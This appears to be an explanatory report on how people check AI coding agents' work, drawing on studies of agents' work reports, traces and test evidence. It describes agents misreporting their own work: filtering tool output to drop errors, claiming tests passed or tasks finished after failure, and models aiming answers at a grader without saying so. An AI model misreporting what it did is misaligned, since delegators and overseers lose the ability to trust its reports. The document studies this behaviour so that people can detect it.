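# How AI agents show what they did: reports, traces and evidence a delegator can check

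## What does a delegator need in order to check an agent's work?

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in many steps using tools such as a browser, a terminal or an email account. Unlike a chatbot that only answers questions, an agent changes things, for example by editing files, filling in forms or sending messages. The delegator is the person who gives the agent its task and later decides whether to accept the result.

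Delegators seldom watch an agent work. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents in their jobs and found that they rarely followed an agent in real time and talked most about reviewing its work afterwards. The sample is narrow, since twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company, and the developers mostly delegated small tasks. But longer tasks are hardly easier to watch. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, describe work that runs over several sessions, where even the next agent to take up the task depends on the record the previous one left. The delegator therefore has to judge the work from the material available afterwards.

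### From instruction to decision

Suppose that customers of a small online shop cannot log in if they type a capital letter in their email address, even when their password is right. The website's developer gives a coding agent one instruction, to fix the login bug and open a pull request. A pull request is a proposed code change, with a description, that other people review before it enters the main copy of the software.

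A run is one execution of the task, from the instruction to the agent's final message. The language model inside the agent only produces text, and the software around it, the harness, turns some of that text into action. When the model writes a request to open a file or run a command (a tool call), the harness executes it and returns the result, which the model uses to write its next request. On the login task, the agent first searches for every file that mentions logging in. It reads the relevant one and finds that the code looks up the email address exactly as the customer typed it, while the shop stores all addresses in lower case. It changes one line so that the code converts the address to lower case first, and writes a new test that logs in as "Anna@Example.com". It then runs the project's tests, which output "48 passed". It saves the change as a commit, a snapshot of the code with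 its own identifier, sends it to GitHub, the site that hosts the project, and opens the pull request there. Its final message is "Fixed the login bug. Customers can now log in whatever capitals they type. All tests pass."

That message is the report, the agent's own account of what it did. It contains three claims, which are statements that someone could check. The harness has also stored the trace, a step-by-step record of everything the model wrote, every tool call and every result.

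Commercial products follow much the same order. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent remembers context within the same pull request* (2025) describes an agent that opens a draft pull request, makes its changes in the background and then requests a review from the delegator. The delegator can accept the change, reject it, send it back with a comment, or look further before deciding. If the project requires approvals, GitHub does not count the delegator's approval of the agent's pull request, so another reviewer must approve it.

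### What an agent can hand back

The closing message is one of several things the shop's developer might open. The table lists the main kinds and the person or program that produces each.

| What the delegator receives | Who or what produces it | The question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Summary (the report) | The agent | What does the agent claim to have done? |
| Diff, a line-by-line comparison of files before and after | Version-control software | Which lines of the login code changed? |
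| Test output | The test program; often the agent wrote the tests and chose the command | Did these particular checks pass, on this code, under these conditions? |
| Citation | The agent writes the pointer; the file, log or web page exists apart from it | Where should a reader look for support for this sentence? |
| Screenshot or recording | The browser or operating system captures the image; the agent often picks the moment | What did the screen show at that moment? |
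| Trace | The harness, which also stores the model's own text | Which steps did the agent take, and what came back? |
| Manifest, a list of everything the run changed, with the state before and after | The harness or the application, if either logs changes as they happen; otherwise the agent | What changed besides the login code? |

The last row matters because runs have side effects, which are changes outside the main deliverable. To try out its fix, the agent might create a test customer in the shop's database and leave it there. The diff would not show this customer because a diff covers only the files being compared.

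The middle column does not divide cleanly. In a trace, the harness captured the results of the commands, but the model wrote the explanations between them. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed a developer who estimated that his agent was wrong about its own reasons a tenth of the time but always sounded confident. Citations are also mixed. *Introducing Codex* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of a coding agent that runs in its cloud, includes instructions that tell the agent to cite line numbers in a file or in stored terminal output for its statements, and to make sure that the passage is relevant. Because the agent chooses the passage, a citation can lead to a genuine record that does not support the statement.

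Some products steer the delegator away from the raw record. When Google launched its agent platform Antigravity (2025), it called scrolling through raw tool calls tedious and instead offered task lists, plans, screenshots and browser recordings, all of which the agent generates, for checking "at a glance". The complaint is fair, since participants in the user studies of *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) missed small but consequential errors when they read a verbose list of an agent's steps. But a task list still belongs with the summary in the table above, because the agent wrote it.

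An independent record is evidence that the harness, the application or another party captured and that the agent did not write. For the login task, independent records include the diff, the harness's copy of the test output, and the entry the shop's server makes when a customer logs in.

### Three questions about any piece of evidence

For each item in the bundle, the delegator can ask the following:

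- Did something other than the agent produce this?
- Does it bear on the claim?
- Does it concern the version that the agent delivered?

A piece of evidence can pass on any two of these and still leave the claim unsupported.

A delegator needs to know who produced a piece of evidence. Suppose the agent's report on the login task includes what looks like test output, "48 passed in 3.1 seconds", but the trace shows that the test command timed out and returned nothing. The model wrote that text itself. A developer can't tell this from the report alone but would see it within a minute of opening the harness's log.

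An agent can also filter a genuine record before the delegator sees it. Yang and colleagues, who studied conversations between real developers and their coding agents, describe an agent that ran Biome, a program that checks code for errors and formatting, and kept only the output lines containing the word "Checked". All that remained was a statement that Biome had checked 236 files and applied no fixes, and the agent reported "All clean". Later validation found a formatting error and showed that Biome can print the same line alongside error messages. The agent's filter had removed the part of the output that could have contradicted its claim.

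One remedy is to have another machine run the tests. Many GitHub projects have automated checks, called workflows, that run on GitHub's own service. By default, when GitHub's agent pushes changes, the workflows don't run until a person has inspected the proposal and pressed a button, because workflows may have access to passwords and other secrets. A developer who looks at a new pull request may therefore see only the results of tests that the agent ran in its own working environment. According to GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026), administrators can now waive the approval step, which gives faster feedback but removes that protection for secrets.

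A delegator also needs evidence that bears on the claim. Suppose the harness did record 48 passes, but the new login test replaces the shop's customer database with a mock, a stand-in that returns a valid customer whatever address it receives. The test will pass with or without the fix, so it shows that the login code runs without crashing, but not that customers can log in. Yang and colleagues found an agent that made a similar mistake with a plugin, an add-on for another program. The agent tested the plugin's start-up against a mock in 19 milliseconds and told the user that it should start normally. The user tried at once, and the program still hung.

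Developers have reasons for relying on test results anyway. One told Dhanorkar and colleagues that it is easier to see from the results that something is broken than to go through the code. Another would treat the code as a black box, provided that people took full responsibility for testing and could guarantee that the tests captured everything the designer wanted. That argument depends almost entirely on this condition, which is not met when the same agent writes both the fix and the test and nobody reads the test.

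The delegator also needs evidence that comes from the version they received. An agent might run sound tests against a real copy of the database, see them pass, and then tidy the code before pushing it, moving the conversion to lower case into a function that the login page never calls. The test output would be authentic and relevant to the claim, but it would describe code that the delegator did not receive. In one of the cases that Yang and colleagues analysed, an agent pushed a fix and reported the live service as "deployed and healthy". The healthy result was for an older commit; the old process was still running, and the new build had not started. In another, the agent told the user that a fix was "already on that PR", when the pull request had merged more than an hour before the fix existed.

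Commit identifiers help a delegator match the delivered code to the right trace. Since March 2026, each commit by GitHub's Copilot coding agent has carried a permanent link to the full log of the session behind it, according to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026). The delegator still has to check whether the tests in that log ran before or after the last edit. Developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues also felt they had to review the whole change again after each fix, because the agent might have altered something else.

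### Result, process and report

Checking an agent's work can mean three things. Checking the result means looking at the state of the world after the run, such as whether Anna can log in. Checking the process means looking at how the agent got there. Checking the report means comparing its claims with the records.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, distinguishes an agent's report from the result. An agent that books flights may end by saying it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. The guide also sketches a test for a task similar to the login bug, in which an agent must fix a site that lets people in with an empty password. Some of the proposed checks cover the result: the site must reject an empty password, and the security log must contain an entry for a blocked attempt. Others cover the process,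 such as whether the trace shows that the agent read the authentication files and ran tests. The example is meant to show Anthropic's full range of checks, but none of them compares the agent's closing message with what happened.

A result that looks correct can hide a bad process. The agent could "fix" the login bug by deleting the password comparison. Anna could then log in, but so could anyone else who typed her address, and a developer who tested only Anna's login would accept the change. A delegator can also make the opposite mistake and approve the steps without checking the answer. In the study of *HANSEL* (2026), an interface for checking the work of web agents, some participants used the pages of evidence as a starting point for their own verification. Others looked mainly at whether the agent had taken the expected actions, and accepted its answer without examining whether those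 actions were correct. An agent that takes an unexpected route has not necessarily failed. Anthropic reports that one of its models failed a flight-booking test as written because it had found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better.

An agent can do the work right and still get the report wrong. One agent that Yang and colleagues examined correctly created four new to-do files but reported that the number of pending items had risen from 6 to 14, when it had risen to 10. On the login task, the agent might repair the login page properly but claim that it had also repaired the password-reset page, which it never touched. An agent can also fail at the task and report the failure accurately. If it reports "I changed the lookup, but the new test still fails and customers still cannot log in", the delegator has an accurate basis for the next step. The delegator is worst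 off when the agent fails and reports success. One agent in the same collection merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the code and reported "Done", but it had pushed to a branch that the pull request did not track. The change reached the pull request only after the user noticed that the pull request still showed conflicts and questioned the report.

For this reason Yang and colleagues treat task success and faithful reporting as distinct properties, neither of which establishes the other. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the 435 reports they sampled. An error in a report can also persist after the review, because whoever continues the work later, person or agent, is likely to read the old report and unlikely to retrace the steps behind it. If the report wrongly lists the password-reset page as repaired, the page may go unchecked until a customer complains.

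A delegator may be unable to carry out these checks even with good evidence. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) hold that a delegator can inspect an outcome directly only if they have the ability, tools and authority to evaluate it, and the outcome is available and not prohibitively complex. Otherwise, someone or something else, such as an auditor, must verify it. The shop's developer meets these conditions and can try Anna's login on a test copy of the site. The shop's owner could try the login too, but cannot read code and would learn nothing from the diff. Professionals face the same limit when they work with unfamiliar tools. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that he had released a feature written in the programming language Go after reviewing every line and finding that the lines "looked legit", though he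 had not known the language a month earlier.

How much checking is worth doing also depends on the stakes, and Tomašev and colleagues single out reversibility, the degree to which someone can undo the effects of a task. A bad pull request does the shop little harm as long as nobody has merged it, because the developer can close it. But if the agent sent a password-reset email to every customer while testing its fix, the developer can't undo that by closing the pull request.

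## How often do agents misreport their own work?

Yang and colleagues (November 2026) found that more than a third of coding agents' reports contained a false or unsupported claim. They used *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection that Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues assembled from developers who had agreed to publish the logs of their sessions with coding agents. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counts 5,785 sessions from 198 repositories in that collection, recorded between January and April 2026. It attributes about 95% of the responses with a labelled model to Anthropic's Claude family.

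### The sample of 435 reports

Yang and colleagues drew 500 sessions at random and looked for one report in each. Thirty-three sessions had none, and the researchers excluded another 32 reports that were, or might have been, outside the study's scope. One author compared the claims in the remaining 435 reports with the conversation and tool records from before each report, and another verified the labels. A claim counted as faithful only if the records supported its full scope, its conditions and the version of the work it described. It counted as unfaithful if the records contradicted it, or if it asserted something identifiable beyond what they established. The researchers did not mark an agent down merely for not running a test.

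They found no unfaithful claims in 273 reports, one in 62, two in 43, and three or more in 57. In total, 162 of the 435 reports (37.24%) contained at least one. Of those 162, 100 contained more than one, so a delegator who catches one unfaithful claim has good reason to look for another.

The true share could be higher. Claims that lacked evidence were left unresolved, but their reports stayed in the total, so some reports counted as clean may contain unconfirmed errors. The second labeller verified existing labels and might have disagreed more often if labelling the reports from scratch. The sample covers only coding and leaves out private company code, and developers who opt into public logging are probably early adopters.

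### What the false claims are about

Yang and colleagues needed many known cases of unfaithful claims to sort them into kinds, and took them from the analysis by Tang and colleagues. That team combined SWE-chat with a second collection of exported chat histories, 20,574 sessions in all, and used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to find where a developer corrected or objected to the agent. Two experts reviewed 200 of the 16,118 episodes it found and judged 93% genuine. In 22.58% of the episodes, the agent had misreported the status of its own work. Only breaking an explicit instruction and misreading what the developer wanted were more common.

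In one example, a developer asked the agent to recheck, item by item, that a task was complete and working. The agent replied that all ten parts were in place. The feature relied on a database column that did not exist, and the developer's next message contained the resulting error.

The 22.58% is a share of complaints, so it leaves out false claims that no developer noticed. Yang and colleagues kept the cases from this category in which a user challenged a particular claim and the agent then admitted or corrected the error, because the two messages together show which claim was wrong. Two authors independently sorted 339 claims into four categories and eleven subtypes. Their agreement averaged a kappa of 0.757, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They excluded another 56 claims because they could not tell from the records what had happened.

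| Category | Subtype | Claims | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreported observations (13.3%) | Quantities | 11 | A number conflicts with the record or goes beyond it |
| | Actions | 13 | The agent did not do what it lists, or did it at another time |
| | Check outcomes | 21 | The check did not return the verdict the agent gives |
| Misattributed evidence (8.3%) | Source | 3 | The information came from somewhere else |
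| | Object | 13 | The work or result belongs to another feature or service |
| | Version | 12 | The work or result belongs to another version |
| Overstated task success (69.3%) | Completeness | 110 | A required part is still missing |
| | Conditions | 71 | The code fails in a situation that the claim covers |
| | Intermediate results as proof | 56 | A genuine step does not establish the effect claimed |
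| Faulty technical explanations (12.4%) | Causes | 25 | A guess appears as an established cause |
| | Rules | 17 | A rule about how a tool behaves is wrong |

Some claims fall under more than one subtype, so the counts add up to more than 339.

The last subtype of overstated success covers a failed database repair. A user reported errors about missing tables. The agent added calls to a routine meant to create the tables, and reported that this "ensures tables exist" before other parts of the program look for them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent reread its routine only when challenged. The routine processed the SQL instructions for creating tables in chunks, and discarded any chunk that began with a comment, a note that the database ignores. Every chunk began with one, so the routine created no tables. The diff showed a real change, but a list of the database's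 tables after the restart would have shown that the claim was false.

The agent that reported "Done" after 225 passing tests had the code ready but had pushed it to the wrong repository. The pull request tracked a branch in the contributor's fork, a separate copy of the project, but the agent had pushed the merged code to a new branch in the main repository. After the user objected, the agent tried pushing again under the branch name it expected, and the pull request did not change. It eventually found the mistake, connected to the fork, pushed the merge there, and checked that the pull request pointed to the right commit and could merge. The tests really had passed, but they checked the code's behaviour and could not detect where the agent had pushed it.

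Failures that occur under particular conditions are harder to see. One agent raised a service's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see every finding. But the page still requested 100 results each time, which overrode the new default. Errors in the smaller categories can appear in otherwise sound work. One agent listed seven places where it had added a tooltip, a small pop-up explanation, but for one of them, a chart button, it had only imported the necessary code. Another agent observed that an audio player was silent and named one component as the cause, though none of its tests had isolated that component.

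The 69.3% figure covers only claims that users caught and agents conceded. Users are likely to notice a broken feature when they try it, but they may never discover that an explanation of why a feature works is wrong. Overstated success may therefore make up a smaller share of all unfaithful claims than of the claims counted here.

### What happens after a user objects

Dealing with a false claim takes time even after the user catches it. Yang and colleagues followed 286 of the cases from the report to the last activity that dealt with the problem, including any repair. On average, the user took 4.3 further turns (consecutive messages counted as one turn), and the agent spent 12.71 minutes responding and running tools. The medians were lower, at three turns and 5.57 minutes, because a few long cases raised the averages. The slowest tenth took more than half an hour. These times exclude the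 gaps in which the user read, tested and typed, so they understate the time the delegator spent. They also include finishing work that the agent had wrongly reported as finished, which someone would have had to do anyway.

The researchers also classified 40.28% of users' messages in these cases as dissatisfied, against 17.90% in a random comparison group from other sessions. The share was still 30.71% after excluding users' first objections. Some of that frustration was surely about the broken software, since the comparison group was not matched for whether anything had failed.

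### Checking claims against the trace automatically

Few delegators will compare the report with the trace for every run, as the annotators did. Yang and colleagues built a program to do this, FaithDetector, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It receives the complete report and the trace up to that point, but not the user's later complaints. It lists the checkable claims, searches the trace for records relevant to each one, and labels the claim faithful or unfaithful, with excerpts and a reason. The taxonomy guides the comparison. For a claim of completion, for example, FaithDetector has to consider which required parts and conditions the records cover.

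The researchers compared it with a baseline that used the same model, reports and traces but received only a one-line request to find unfaithful claims. They tested both on 2,356 claims from 409 of the sampled reports, using the annotators' labels as the reference.

| Unfaithful claims | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Precision: the share of flagged claims that really were unfaithful | 90.93% | 78.75% |
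| Recall: the share of unfaithful claims that the method flagged | 86.98% | 59.71% |

The published figures imply that a strong model simply asked to look for false claims missed about four in ten of them. They also imply that roughly 480 of the 2,356 claims, about one in five, were unfaithful, and that FaithDetector missed around 60 of these and raised around 40 false alarms.

One agent reported that a list had "infinite scroll", but the saved code loaded more entries only when someone pressed a button. The baseline missed this difference and FaithDetector flagged it. FaithDetector can also be too strict. In another report, the agent claimed that an installation command had generated a certain file. The file was absent before the command ran, the command succeeded, and it normally creates that file. The annotators accepted the claim, but FaithDetector rejected it because the agent had not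 looked for the file afterwards.

The same team wrote the taxonomy, labelled the claims and built the detector, and they acknowledge that their labels may contain the same errors as the detector's output. The test also excluded every claim that the records could not confirm or refute. A delegator cannot exclude such claims, and may care most about something the trace never captured, such as whether a customer received an email.

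### Failed tasks reported as successes

Some claims in a coding report are minor, so a delegator may also want to know how often an agent wrongly says the task is done. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured this outside ordinary coding work, using tests in which a program can inspect the result.

The larger set came from tau2-bench, where an agent handles requests from a simulated customer of an airline, a shop or a phone company. A program then checks whether the company's database ended in the correct state. Advani collected 9,876 public runs by eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and found that 1,730 had failed. He searched the closing messages of the failed runs for telltale phrases. In 616 of them, or 36%, the agent claimed success, for instance by telling a customer that a refund had gone through when the database held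 no record of it. In 753 it admitted it could not finish or handed the customer to a person, and the rest were unclear. He also read 200 messages himself, and his judgment matched the phrase search in 91.5% of cases.

False success made up nearly half of the failures in the airline and shop tasks but only 3% in the phone company's tasks. In the phone company's tasks, the simulated customer could check the state of things independently, which may have discouraged or exposed false claims. Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis because it rests on one setting with 15 cases. The models also differed widely. GPT-5.2 claimed success in 13% of its failures and Qwen3-Max-Thinking in 79%. Qwen3-Max-Thinking is a reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before answering, but in its false successes it tended to use that text to justify why the action should have worked instead of checking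 whether it had.

All of these are shares of failed runs, but a delegator who reads "your refund has been processed" does not know whether the run failed, and would find it more useful to know how often such messages are wrong. If every successful run also ended with a claim of success, 11% to 12% of all success claims in the airline and shop tasks were false. Rates for agents that operate Android apps are in a similar range. *Coati* (2026), which introduces one such agent, reports that the AndroidWorld test's evaluator failed 5.4% of the tasks Coati declared complete, compared with 7.5% for Midscene and 14.5% for FinalRun, two rival agents. Coati's developers ran the comparison themselves, under what they describe as identical conditions.

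False success reports appear far more common in Advani's second set, which comes from a test called AppWorld. Agents in this test carry out tasks in simulated email, payment and music apps, and write "success" or "fail" into a status field when they finish. They wrote "success" in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs that had a status. Many had read data from the apps without changing anything and then declared the task done. But the figure comes from older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, and from two agent designs that sometimes admitted failure. Advani excluded two other designs that always wrote "success" when they finished, whatever the result, and 3,120 runs that never recorded a status.

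These percentages are well below or above the 37% for coding reports because they measure something else. For example, if an agent completes a task but reports the wrong number of files, Advani counts the run as a success, while Yang and colleagues count it as unfaithful reporting.

### Why training may reward confident reports

Developers train agents partly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a scorer rates each attempt, and training makes the highly rated behaviour more likely. If the scorer is a program that runs tests on the code, the agent's closing message doesn't affect the rating. An agent that writes "customers can now log in" after a broken fix loses points only for the fix. Tang and colleagues suggest that current training favours correct code and answers that sound complete, because honest reporting is harder to measure.

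The incentive could be worse when the scorer is another language model that reads the run. Advani asked five such judges, with several prompts, whether agents had completed their tasks. He measured how often a judge rated a false success as more likely to have failed than a real success. The best combination of judge and prompt did so 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and giving the judge the full task specification did not help. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of the judges rated runs with confident closing language 0.27 to 0.36 closer to "completed" than runs in which the agent admitted failure, whatever the outcome. In a preliminary test, rewriting an honest admission in a confident style changed the verdict in roughly 20% to 25% of cases. If a developer used such a judge to train an agent, the agent would score higher on a failed task by sounding confident than by admitting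 the failure.

FaithDetector's much better scores do not contradict this, because it runs on a newer model, checks one claim at a time, and takes its reference labels from the same trace it reads. Advani's labels come from the database, which the trace may not fully reveal. He found that a simple statistical program that learned which words accompany false success outperformed the judges. When allowed to flag 10% of runs for human review, it caught 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. However, half of its flags were false alarms, and it worked less well on a type of customer missing from its training data.

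Yang and colleagues cite two systems in which training produced unearned praise. Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that learned to predict what an agent's tools would return, began adding assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from a judge but did not make the predictions more accurate. An assistant trained with a method called SALMON added notes calling its own answers helpful or perfect, and its developers responded by adding a rule against judging its own performance. But in another experiment they cite, a GPT-4 judge preferred fixed persuasive text that contained nothing about the task less than 1% of the time.

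Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which describes the model's testing before release, also offers some evidence from the model's internal activity. Researchers studied transcripts that monitoring had flagged as concerning, using a tool that turns this activity into short written descriptions. They repeatedly found that the model represented its task as having a grader to satisfy, including in an expense audit whose prompt never mentioned one. In other transcripts, the model invented facts while its internal activity represented them as invented. The transcripts were chosen because they looked bad and mostly came from an early version of the model, so they show that this can happen but are little help in estimating how often.

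No experiment has yet shown that training rewards cause the false reports found in real sessions. Some may have a simpler explanation. For example, the agent that tried to create the missing tables may have inferred from its edit that they now existed. Tang and colleagues could not determine a cause for 48% of the misreporting episodes they found.

Changing the reward could also cause new problems. If training penalises only false claims, an agent can avoid the penalty by claiming very little. Yang and colleagues propose scoring three reports of the same work: one overstated, one accurate and one so hedged that it hides real progress. All three should get the same task score, but only the accurate one should get full marks for reporting. In the tooltip case, the accurate report would keep the locations the agent had updated and correct the entry for the chart button. They also warn that an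 agent trained against an imperfect detector may learn to evade it.

### Do newer models report more honestly?

The trend in real sessions is unclear. Tang and colleagues found that developers' objections per message declined between February 2025 and April 2026, while misreporting made up a growing share of those objections. That share can grow even if false reports are becoming rarer, as long as other errors are declining faster. The growth may also reflect where people use agents. Sessions in a command-line terminal became more common over the period, and misreporting accounted for 26.66% of objections there, compared with 20.36% in code editors. When the researchers analysed terminals and editors separately, the increase was no longer statistically significant in either.

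Developers' own tests cover models released since then, and these mostly show improvement. Anthropic ran an automated audit of Opus 5, released in July 2026, that tested the model on about 1,600 scenarios, twice each, and scored its behaviour. One measure, "false completion claims", covers claims that a task is complete, successful or verified when it is not. Another covers failures to disclose bad or lazy behaviour in the model's earlier use of tools. Anthropic describes Opus 5 as its most aligned model to date on the audit as a whole. The scores run up to 10 and reflect how often or how severely a behaviour occurs, so a delegator cannot convert them into a percentage of false reports.

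Anthropic also gave Opus 5 small data-analysis projects with a planted flaw, such as code that recorded broken measurements as zero. Opus 5 reported the flaw every time, as did two earlier models, so the test no longer distinguishes between them. The test covers only flaws in material the model was given, which are easier to admit than flaws in its own work. On factual questions, Opus 5 answered more accurately than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but it also gave wrong answers more often instead of declining to answer.

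The largest reported gain is in summaries of code, where the rate of dishonest summaries fell to 4.6%, from 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6, according to Digital Applied (2026), a company blog that reviewed Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The rate depends on how hard the test pushes a model to misreport, so 4.6% does not predict the rate in everyday use. *Section 4a*, an outside summary of the card for an earlier model, Mythos Preview, also reports large reductions in omissions and misleading claims about the model's own actions. It notes occasional cases in which the model considered how a grader would score its work without writing this in its visible reasoning.

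OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes a simulation on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The flags were not specific to false reports, so the rate of false reports may have fallen by more or less than half. OpenAI cautions that a model with no observed failures may still be unreliable in some settings, partly because models can recognise when they are being tested. It also found that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, which makes that part of the trace less useful for catching a false report.

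## Which evidence exposes errors, and which only reassures?

An agent's closing message is weaker evidence of success the more often the agent sends the same message after failing. In Advani's customer-service runs, GPT-5.2 seldom claimed success after failing, so its message that a refund has gone through is decent evidence that it has. Qwen3-Max-Thinking claimed success after most of its failures, so a customer learns little from the same message.

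Test output, citations, screenshots and explanations are useful to a delegator only to the degree that they would look different if the work were wrong.

### What a signal is worth

Evidence gives false reassurance when it raises confidence but would have looked much the same if the work were wrong. If the shop's developer trusts the login fix because the test against the mock database passed, the developer is falsely reassured even if the fix works.

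Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the size of the change that a signal justifies. It is simplest in terms of odds, the chance that the work is right divided by the chance that it is wrong:

Odds after the signal = odds before the signal × likelihood ratio

Likelihood ratio = probability of the signal if the work is right ÷ probability of the signal if the work is wrong

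A signal that is equally common in good and bad runs has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose 80 of every 100 tasks an agent hands back are right, so the odds are 4 to 1 before the delegator looks at anything. A weak signal that appears in 95% of the good runs and 60% of the bad ones accompanies 76 good results and 12 bad ones, so 86% of the results with that signal are right. A strong signal that appears in 95% of the good runs and only 10% of the bad ones accompanies 76 good results and 2 bad ones, so 97% are right.

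| | Weak signal | Strong signal |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | 1.58 | 9.5 |
| Odds after seeing it | 6.3 to 1 | 38 to 1 |
| Probability that the work is right, signal present | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| Probability that the work is right, signal absent | 0.33 | 0.18 |

Both signals appear equally often when the work is right, so a delegator who has looked closely only at successful runs cannot tell them apart. A developer who feels 97% sure after seeing the weak signal is falsely reassured, because that signal justifies only 86% confidence. The weak signal is still useful because its absence lowers the probability that the work is right to one in three, so a failing test can deserve close attention even when a pass would be weak evidence.

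Several signals count as separate evidence only if they could have come out differently from one another. If the agent repeats one test result in its summary, pull request description and final message, the delegator still has only one signal.

Advani's figures allow a rough calculation with real data. If every successful run also ends with a claim of success, the ratio is about 7.7 for GPT-5.2 (1 ÷ 0.13) and 1.3 for Qwen3-Max-Thinking (1 ÷ 0.79). From the same starting probability of 0.8, a claim of success would raise the probability to 0.97 for the first model and 0.84 for the second. Delegators can seldom do this calculation, because someone has to check failed runs independently to find out how often the signal accompanies bad work.

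### Do explanations help people catch errors?

Researchers have studied explanations more than most other signals. They hoped that showing people a system's reasons would let them see when those reasons were bad, and so reduce over-reliance. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, defines over-reliance as accepting a system's incorrect output or giving the system decisions it should not make.

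When an AI is much more accurate than the people it advises, anything that makes them agree with it more often raises their score, whether or not they can tell good advice from bad. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed this accuracy gap in early studies where people who saw an AI's explanations made better decisions than people working alone. The AI alone would have done better still. In one study on nutrition, people scored 46%, the AI 75%, and the two together 74%.

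Their own experiment removed the AI's advantage by using items on which it was about as accurate as an average person. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was 84% accurate on the reviews and 65% accurate on the LSAT. About 100 people completed each version of each task. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's answer with a confidence score, and others also saw an explanation, either highlighted phrases or a short written argument.

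On beer reviews, people who saw the AI's answer and confidence score reached 89% accuracy, against 82% for people working alone. Adding an explanation of the AI's answer gave 88%, a difference within chance. Explanations brought no significant gain on the other tasks either, and those written by a human expert did no better than automatic ones. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong, so the gains on questions the AI got right cancelled the losses on those it got wrong. On book reviews, though, explaining the AI's answer raised accuracy by 5% on the questions the AI got wrong, perhaps because most people could see those mistakes for themselves.

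The LSAT task shows why an explanation can carry so little information. No automatic method produced reasonable explanations, so one of the researchers wrote them, condensing explanations from a preparation book for correct answers and composing supporting arguments of similar tone and length for wrong ones. The arguments for wrong answers were therefore as polished as those for right answers, so polish had a likelihood ratio of about 1. Participants could tell right answers from wrong ones only by working through the logic.

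Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, suspected that people rarely weigh each explanation but form a general opinion of how competent the system is. They tested whether making people think first would help. In their online experiment, 199 people had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in photographed meals with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI suggested replacements and estimated the carbohydrate saved and the similarity in flavour. It was wrong on a quarter of the questions, always because it did not recognise the ingredient highest in carbohydrates.

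Some participants saw the suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to decide before seeing them, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see them. The researchers call these last three designs cognitive forcing.

| Share of answers that found the right ingredient to replace | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with explanation and cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
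| Questions on which the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Cognitive forcing more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, but people still did much worse than those who had no AI. Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and those who trusted and liked their version of the system more tended to do worse when the AI erred. Cognitive forcing helped people who enjoy demanding thought more than it helped others.

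Every participant who saw a suggestion also saw an explanation, so the experiment can't show how much harm the explanation itself did. The AI's display did contain a clue to its mistake, because its list of recognised ingredients left out the main source of carbohydrate. Participants had to compare the list with the photograph to notice this. The estimates of carbohydrate and flavour were easier to read, but they would have looked equally precise whether the AI had the right ingredient or the wrong one.

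Some people may not read explanations at all. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) assumed that participants would read every explanation in detail, but its data showed that this was false. Explanations can also fail to help with newer systems. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites an experiment by Si and colleagues in which people who received explanations from ChatGPT were less accurate when its answer was wrong. It also cites work in which people kept rejecting correct answers despite explanations.

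### Explanations that make an answer easier to check

Fok and Weld, who had worked on the experiment with the reviews and LSAT questions, later proposed a reason for these results. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that an explanation helps someone make a decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer.

Their main example is a maze in which an AI highlights a path that it claims leads from the entrance to the exit. Finding a path can take a long search, but anyone can follow the highlighted one and see whether it crosses a wall. An explanation of how the AI searched the maze would not allow this check. If the highlighted path does cross a wall, another path may still exist. If the maze has three exits and the AI claims to have found the nearest, one highlighted path does little to support the claim, because the person would still need the shortest path to each of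 the other two.

Many explanations show an AI's reasoning but leave its answer unchecked. In one of the paper's examples, an AI labels a film review positive and highlights the sentence that influenced it most, which praises the special effects. That sentence is positive, but the review ends by calling the film terrible. Highlighting works much better when someone asks where Albert Einstein was born and the AI marks the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that names Ulm. On the login task, the agent's account of why it changed the email lookup resembles the highlighted praise. A successful login as "Anna@Example.com" on a test copy of the shop is closer to the path through the maze.

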